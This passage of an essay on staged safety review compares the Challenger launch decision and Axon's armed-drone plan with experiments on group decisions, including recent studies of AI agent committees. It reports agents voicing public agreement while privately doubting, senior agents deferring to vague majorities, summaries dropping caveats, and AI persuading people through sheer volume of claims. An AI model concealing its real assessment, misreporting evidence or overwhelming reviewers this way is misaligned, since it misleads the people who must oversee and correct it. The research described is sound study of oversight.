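Axon paused the project and said in a statement, quoted in Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), that the announcement "was intended to initiate a conversation". Smith also called it unfortunate that some members had withdrawn before the company could address their technical questions. His complaint is fair about the school plan, which was only days old, but weak about armed drones in general, which the board had discussed for over a year. The board's chair, law professor Barry Friedman, saw no reason for the hurry. He says in Fronteras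 Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* that Axon could not have produced anything for a couple of years and was "jumping over the head of the board".

The resignations probably contributed to the pause, but there had also been a public outcry. EFF (2022), a digital rights group, thanked the nine members who resigned, one of whom was on its staff, and the people who had protested online. EFF described the plan as thwarted "for now", and the caution was justified. In January 2023 the former members published their reasons for opposing the pilot, and the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* says Axon was still pushing the idea. Later that year Axon bought a company that made military drones, according to The Markup.

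### The same questions put to both cases

| | Challenger | Axon |
|---|---|---|
| Who argued for going ahead? | Marshall's booster managers, then four Thiokol executives | The chief executive, who also made the decision |
| What argument carried the decision? | Nobody could prove that the seals would fail | The school shooting called for a new solution at once |
| Did the objectors put it in writing? | Yes, on charts faxed to Marshall and Florida, but the signed recommendation replaced them | They recorded a vote, and published their reasons eight months later |
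| Who heard the objection? | Marshall's managers, but nobody at Levels II or I | Axon, before the announcement |
| What could the overruled people still do? | Refuse to sign, and testify after the accident | Resign and tell the public why |

In both cases, the people who wanted to go ahead changed the question. Thiokol's engineers had prepared to show that a cold launch was outside their experience, but then had to show that it would fail. Axon's board had reviewed a limited trial, but the company presented the drone to the public as a response to school shootings. A written finding gives some protection against this if it states the exact question the reviewers answered, because later readers can then see whether the decision was about a different one.

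Axon's advisers could also leave without losing much, since they had other jobs. A Thiokol engineer who went public on the night of 27 January would have risked his career and had about twelve hours to find someone who could stop the launch. Thiokol demoted McDonald after he testified and restored him only under pressure from Congress. He later became a vice-president and worked on redesigning the boosters, as Coaching for Leaders' *Allan McDonald* recounts.

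Resignation could affect Axon's decision because the drone did not yet exist, but it could not have helped Challenger's crew after launch. A company that sells access to an AI model through its own servers falls between these cases, because it can withdraw the model after an outcry but cannot undo harm already done. If it lets customers download the model, an objection after release comes too late, as McDonald's testimony did.

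Neither case shows how often decision-makers override their reviewers, because both are famous for having gone wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers object to 20 launches. Managers postpone ten and go ahead with the other ten, one of which ends in disaster. Investigators will study the disaster in detail, but the nine safe launches and the ten postponed ones will leave little record, even if some of the delays saved a crew. If Thiokol's executives had kept to their first recommendation, against launching, Challenger would have waited for warmer weather, and Boisjoly might be known, if at all, for delaying a launch by a day over a joint that had never failed in flight.

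## Experiments on persuasion in committees, with people and with AI agents

Experimenters give many small groups the same invented case with a right answer, vary one thing about how the groups work, and count how often they find the answer. Most participants are students with little at stake, but the experiments can show whether a group would have decided differently under another procedure. Approval records can't show this, because nobody can rerun a real decision, such as the one on 27 January 1986 to launch Challenger, with different people taking part.

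### Facts that only one member knows

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts about the candidates, 83% of groups chose the best one, but only about 18% did when the researchers divided the facts so that each member saw a misleading selection. Psychologists call this situation a *hidden profile*, in which the group as a whole has enough information to identify the best option but no single member does.

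*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives a simple example in which three judges choose between two candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses. All three judges know A's three weaknesses and B's three strengths. Each judge also knows two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses that the others don't know. Every judge therefore sees two strengths and three weaknesses in A, and three strengths and two weaknesses in B, so all three vote for B even though A is the better candidate.

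Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. The groups also mentioned shared facts more than unshared ones, by about two standard deviations. Their decisions depended more on how many of the unshared facts they mentioned than on how much of the conversation those facts took up.

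Part of the bias toward shared facts comes from chance. If each of three members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all three know will come up about 66% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, the experimenters paid participants so that everyone wanted the same outcome, and the groups still chose the inferior option most of the time. Memory errors made the bias worse, because colleagues usually corrected a misremembered shared fact but nobody could correct a mistake about a private one.

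People judge new facts by whether they fit the preference they arrived with, and this alone would make almost half of all groups fail even if they shared every relevant fact. Members may also have reasons to withhold facts. *Motivated information processing in group decision making* questions the usual assumption that group members cooperate, and reviews experiments in which they compete. A sponsor is competing whenever she would prefer that the executives not dwell on a particular test.

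In the Heron case, all three executives would have heard from the sponsor that the outside testers rarely got past the filter, while the caveat about the older version was in the reviewers' finding. If every executive reads a written finding before the meeting, they all know what it contains and nobody has to remember it. If only one executive reads it, the company has created a hidden profile.

Groups may also make better use of what individual members know when they believe a question has a right answer. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart had students discuss a murder mystery. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve it, and others believed they could only judge who was most likely guilty. When the crucial clues were not given to every member, the groups that thought they could solve the mystery were more likely to find the culprit.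 Executives deciding whether a risk is acceptable are making a judgement, so they are probably more likely to overlook what one member knows than executives checking whether a filter met a pass mark, which has a right answer.

### How discussion strengthens a leaning

Groups that lean one way before a discussion tend to lean further the same way after it, an effect psychologists call *group polarisation*. Isenberg (1986) reviewed the experiments on its two main explanations. In the first, members compare themselves with the others and shift to look at least as committed as everyone else. In the second, the *persuasive-arguments* account, they shift because they hear new arguments, most of which support the side the group already favoured. Isenberg found support for both, but the effect of arguments was larger, with an average correlation of about 0.75, against 0.44 for the effect of members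 comparing themselves with others.

Suppose there are eight arguments for releasing a model and four against. Four executives each know a different three, two for and one against, and each argument moves a person one step. Each executive starts one step in favour of release. After they pool all twelve arguments, each is four steps in favour, although nobody has pressured anyone and the ratio of arguments for and against is still two to one.

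This need not be a mistake, because if the arguments are sound and independent, eight against four is better evidence than two against one. It becomes a mistake when the pool of arguments is lopsided from the start. A sponsor who brings four more arguments for release moves the executives to eight steps in favour, and a finding with eight sound objections would move them back to zero. On this account, the preliminary body influences the decision mainly by adding arguments the deciding body would not have thought of, so a bare "we recommend delay" should have little effect.

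Polarisation could also widen the disagreement between two bodies. Safety staff who lean towards caution would become more cautious by talking to one another, executives who lean towards release would become keener to release, and each group would then find the other unreasonable. Something similar happened in the NIH mock panels, where members converged within each panel but not between panels.

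### Private votes, appointed critics and real dissenters

Asking people to write down their views before they talk keeps those views independent. But Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions*, found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts that came up afterwards and made worse decisions. NIH panels begin this way, with three reviewers announcing their scores. A deployment committee could collect private judgements, keep them sealed, discuss the evidence and only then compare votes. However, people who have committed themselves on paper may still defend their first view and pay less attention to later facts.

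Another remedy is to appoint a critic, often called a devil's advocate, to argue against the favoured option. In an experiment in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with an appointed critic made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. They also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit of a critic shrinks when the hidden profile is harder to uncover. The paper recommends the method only for teams that are already used to constructive criticism.

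A sincere dissenter seems to stimulate more and better thinking in the rest of a group than someone assigned to play devil's advocate (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001, *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*). Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with a hidden profile. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate beforehand hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even when every member was wrong at the start, largely because they discussed the information more thoroughly. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) presents a general model based on how intensively a group handles information and how biased it is in doing so.

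This is a reason to let a member of the preliminary body who opposes a release attend the executives' meeting, instead of asking an executive to pretend to oppose it. It also suggests that a split finding may be more useful than a unanimous one, provided the executives hear both sides.

Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* points out that experimenters usually give participants more information than people have in real decisions. Experimenters also know which answer is right. Their participants are mostly strangers who, unlike executives, will not work for one another afterwards, so we can learn little from these experiments about what happens when the person who knows an awkward fact reports to the sponsor.

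### The same failure in groups of AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have run similar experiments on *AI agents*, language models that act on their own within a role. These experiments are cheap to repeat. Some of the results apply directly to reviews, because investigators already use agents in safety work, as they did after the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a hidden-profile test. Groups of four agents chose between two options in hiring, investment or property decisions, with 400 trials for each model. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 found the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the weaker groups failed because the experimenters had split the information among the agents.

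Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on one project independently chose the same name for their copy of the code. Approval of a safety case by ten copies of one model is therefore much weaker evidence than approval by ten independent reviewers.

### Agreeing in public and doubting in private

At Thiokol, nobody spoke when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) records both what an agent tells a colleague and what it writes when told that the colleague will never see it. Two agents running on the same model discussed a decision for five rounds. The decision concerned a promotion, a political endorsement or the submission of a manuscript, depending on the scenario. The instructions did not ask the agents to agree,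 win or persuade.

In some runs the researchers gave the first agent a reason to stay on good terms with the second, such as an obligation or a future need for funding. The agent's public and confidential positions differed about 3% of the time without such a reason and about 40% of the time with one. Extra background that only strengthened the agent's own role had no such effect, so the cause was the relationship and not the longer instructions. In the promotion scenario, one agent wrote confidentially that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it considered the evidence insufficient. "Sponsor" here seems to mean a patron of the agent, not the person making the proposal.

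The ten models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its position in 9% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in more than 90%. The experiment covered 750 runs, but each had only two participants, so it tested pressure from one senior colleague, not from a full committee. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues also caution that the confidential answer is just another output, not special evidence of what the model "really" believes. None of the decisions had a right answer, so the public agreement may not have made any of them worse.

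People hide their doubts for reasons that agents lack, such as having a mortgage to pay. But the method would transfer easily to a company. Before the group agrees on its finding, each member of the preliminary body could send the board committee a short written view through a channel closed to the sponsor and the member's manager. If those views regularly differed from the group's findings, the committee would know that the findings reflect pressure.

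### Senior agents that rarely overrule junior ones

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how a senior agent handles reports from its subordinates, using eight models and 12,392 trials based on real records from three institutions. The most relevant test imitates ICLR, a machine-learning conference where reviewers comment on a paper, an *area chair* weighs their comments and makes a recommendation, and a *program chair* makes the final decision.

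The researchers took 118 papers that the conference had accepted or rejected and replaced their reviews with four new ones. Three were vague and argued against the conference's decision, while the fourth cited details of the paper and argued for it. The final decision matched the vague majority 48% of the time, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

Like agreement rates in drug approval, that figure needs a baseline, and here the researchers could measure one. Agents that read the paper without any reviews disagreed with the real decision 31% of the time, so the vague majority accounts for about 17 percentage points. Removing the numerical scores made little difference, but the size of the majority mattered. In a smaller test, agents followed two vague reviews against one specific one 28% of the time, three against one 53% of the time and four against one 62% of the time.

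The second stage rarely changed the decision. The program chair agreed with the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. When the researchers told it to decide independently and to override any recommendation based only on a vote count, it still agreed in 891 of 939. Both chairs read the same documents and apparently ran on the same model, so their errors were unlikely to be independent.

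Spelling out the duties of both chairs reduced majority-following to 28%, which is no more than the paper alone would explain. But it also reduced agreement with the majority when the majority was specific and right, from 99% to 91%, so the instruction made the agents somewhat more contrary as well as more careful.

In another test, an AI agent wrote a parliamentary committee's report from witnesses' evidence. Each key claim in the evidence came with two limitations, such as a small sample or a provisional result. The reports dropped both limitations from 47% of the claims they cited, or 33% when the agent's duties were spelled out. A summary that kept "testers rarely got past the filter" but dropped "an older version" would have helped Heron's sponsor. The 47% is uncertain as an absolute figure, because three people who checked a sample put the loss between 14% and 85%, depending on how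 strictly they read the reports.

Agents did better with errors they could look up. When the researchers planted a false statement about a court case in a lawyer's argument, the judge agent repeated it as fact in only 2.9% of rulings. But it seldom pointed out the error, so a reader of the ruling would not usually learn that one side had misstated the record.

Who sits on a board can matter more than its procedure. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated boards that voted on business proposals, some sound and some with a fatal flaw that a careful reader could find in the text. All the boards ran on GPT-4o and received the same analysis from an AI adviser. They differed only in the attitude to AI that the researchers gave their members.

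| Members' attitude to AI | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Neutral | 100% | 77.0% |
| No mention of AI | 97.5% | 51.4% |
| Sceptical | 97.5% | 14.9% |

The sceptical boards avoided most false approvals without making more false rejections than the trusting ones. Real boards are unlikely to do as well. The sceptics' instructions stressed verification, which amounts to telling them to look for the flaw, and the flaws were detectable. When the evidence is ambiguous, a stricter board will also reject more of the sound proposals. Even with the shared analysis, the trusting boards approved nearly everything, so a good first report does not guarantee a careful second review.

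### What a better advocate is worth

A sponsor who argues well might win more often than her case deserves. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured this using 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 versions of various models acted as judges.

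Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so if only the merits counted, each would win half the time. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63% to over 90% of the time. Giving the advocates a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case changed most judges' averages by less than three percentage points. The better advocates therefore had some advantage beyond knowing which points to raise.

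A judge that resists a skilled advocate may still be a poor judge. One of the least persuadable judges was a small model with its reasoning set to the minimum, and Suttle and Lillis found evidence that some hard-to-persuade judges could not tell strong arguments from weak ones. Similarly, executives who always ignore the sponsor's presentation might be independent-minded, or they might be ignoring everyone, including the safety staff.

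Giving each side its own advocate may not improve accuracy. In *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026) compared a single model with three more elaborate arrangements, including one with two opposing advocates and a judge. On 1,250 questions with known answers, all four scored within 1.5 points of one another on average. The elaborate arrangements changed between 7.5% and 10% of the answers, but only about half of those changes were corrections, so the share of answers changed overstated the benefit.

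Sponsors may soon have AI advocates that are much more persuasive than they are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In the fourth experiment, AI increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

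The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

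The participants were online volunteers discussing public policy with strangers, not executives deciding on a product they know. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the subject. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, though this matters little for a decision made the same afternoon.

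A sponsor with an AI system could overwhelm reviewers more easily in writing than in a spoken meeting, where she can make claims only as fast as she can talk. In the papers she sends beforehand and in written replies to reviewers' questions, she could answer each objection with a dozen new claims that would take the reviewers days to check. A company could limit the length of the sponsor's submission and require a source for every claim. It could also have the preliminary body mark which claims it has checked, since the executives probably could not tell.

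### A direct test of staged review

None of these experiments compares one-stage with two-stage review of an AI deployment. Xie and colleagues come closest, but they studied conference papers, and every paper went through both chairs. A direct test is feasible, and most of its parts already exist.

The researchers would write dossiers on invented AI models, each with test results, a description of the safeguards and a safety case. They would prepare two versions of each dossier, one sound and one with a single serious flaw, such as a test of the wrong filter. Each group would see only one version. Specialists who had not written the dossiers would first confirm that the flaw is real and that a careful reader could find it. Each group would judge twelve dossiers, six of them flawed, without knowing how many were flawed.

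Groups of six would be assigned at random to one of three procedures. Without screening, all six would read the dossier and decide together. Under advisory or binding screening, three would review the dossier first and the other three would decide. Every procedure would use six people because any gain could otherwise come from having more readers.

Half of the groups in each procedure would face a skilled advocate, perhaps an experienced debater with an AI system, who earns money for every approval. The advocate should be able to approach members one at a time before the meeting, as in Caillaud and Tirole's model, and to lobby both the first three and the final deciders. The other groups would get a neutral summary of the same facts, to separate the effect of persuasion from that of extra information.

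Payments should give the deciders less reason to worry about harm than the screeners have, since in theory that gap makes binding power useful. For example, the deciders might lose as much from a flawed release as they gain from a sound one, while the screeners lose ten times as much.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Advisory screening against none | Does a finding change decisions when the deciders may ignore it? |
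| Binding against advisory screening | Do the deciders overrule real warnings or false alarms? |
| With and without an advocate, under advisory screening | How much of the finding's effect can a sponsor undo? |
| With and without an advocate, under binding screening | Does the pressure move to the first body, as it did at Thiokol? |

The two main scores would be the share of flawed dossiers that a group approves and the share of sound ones that it refuses. An approval with a condition that repairs the flaw should count as correct, because otherwise the experiment would not distinguish Heron's identity check from its missing repeat test. Deciders in a random half of the advisory groups could also seal a provisional decision before reading the finding, to test whether writing down a first view makes people harder to persuade.

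The experiment would need a manageable number of people. Suppose the false approval rate is 30% without screening, 16% with advisory screening and 9% with binding screening, as in the earlier worked example. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between no screening and advisory screening at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 140 decisions on flawed dossiers under each procedure. To detect the difference between advisory and binding screening, they need about 350 decisions, or 59 groups, per procedure. Across the three procedures, that is 177 groups and 1,062 people. This is a minimum, because twelve decisions by one group are not fully independent, and measuring how an advocate changes each procedure would take more people. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited over six times this minimum for their four experiments.

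A pilot with AI agents would cost far less than one with human participants. Xie and colleagues spent about $3,000 running their senior agents through the full set of cases. The pilot could show which dossiers are too easy and which instructions are confusing before anyone pays a human participant, though its results would be a poor guide to how far people defer to a boss.

Even the full experiment would miss some of what matters in a company. Nobody's career would depend on the answer, and the planted flaws would only be ones the researchers had thought of. The experiment also could not test a referral rule, because every dossier would reach the review. A company could get closer to real conditions by occasionally slipping an old safety case with a planted flaw into its reviewers' ordinary work, with the board committee's knowledge, and recording how far up the flaw gets before somebody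 stops it.
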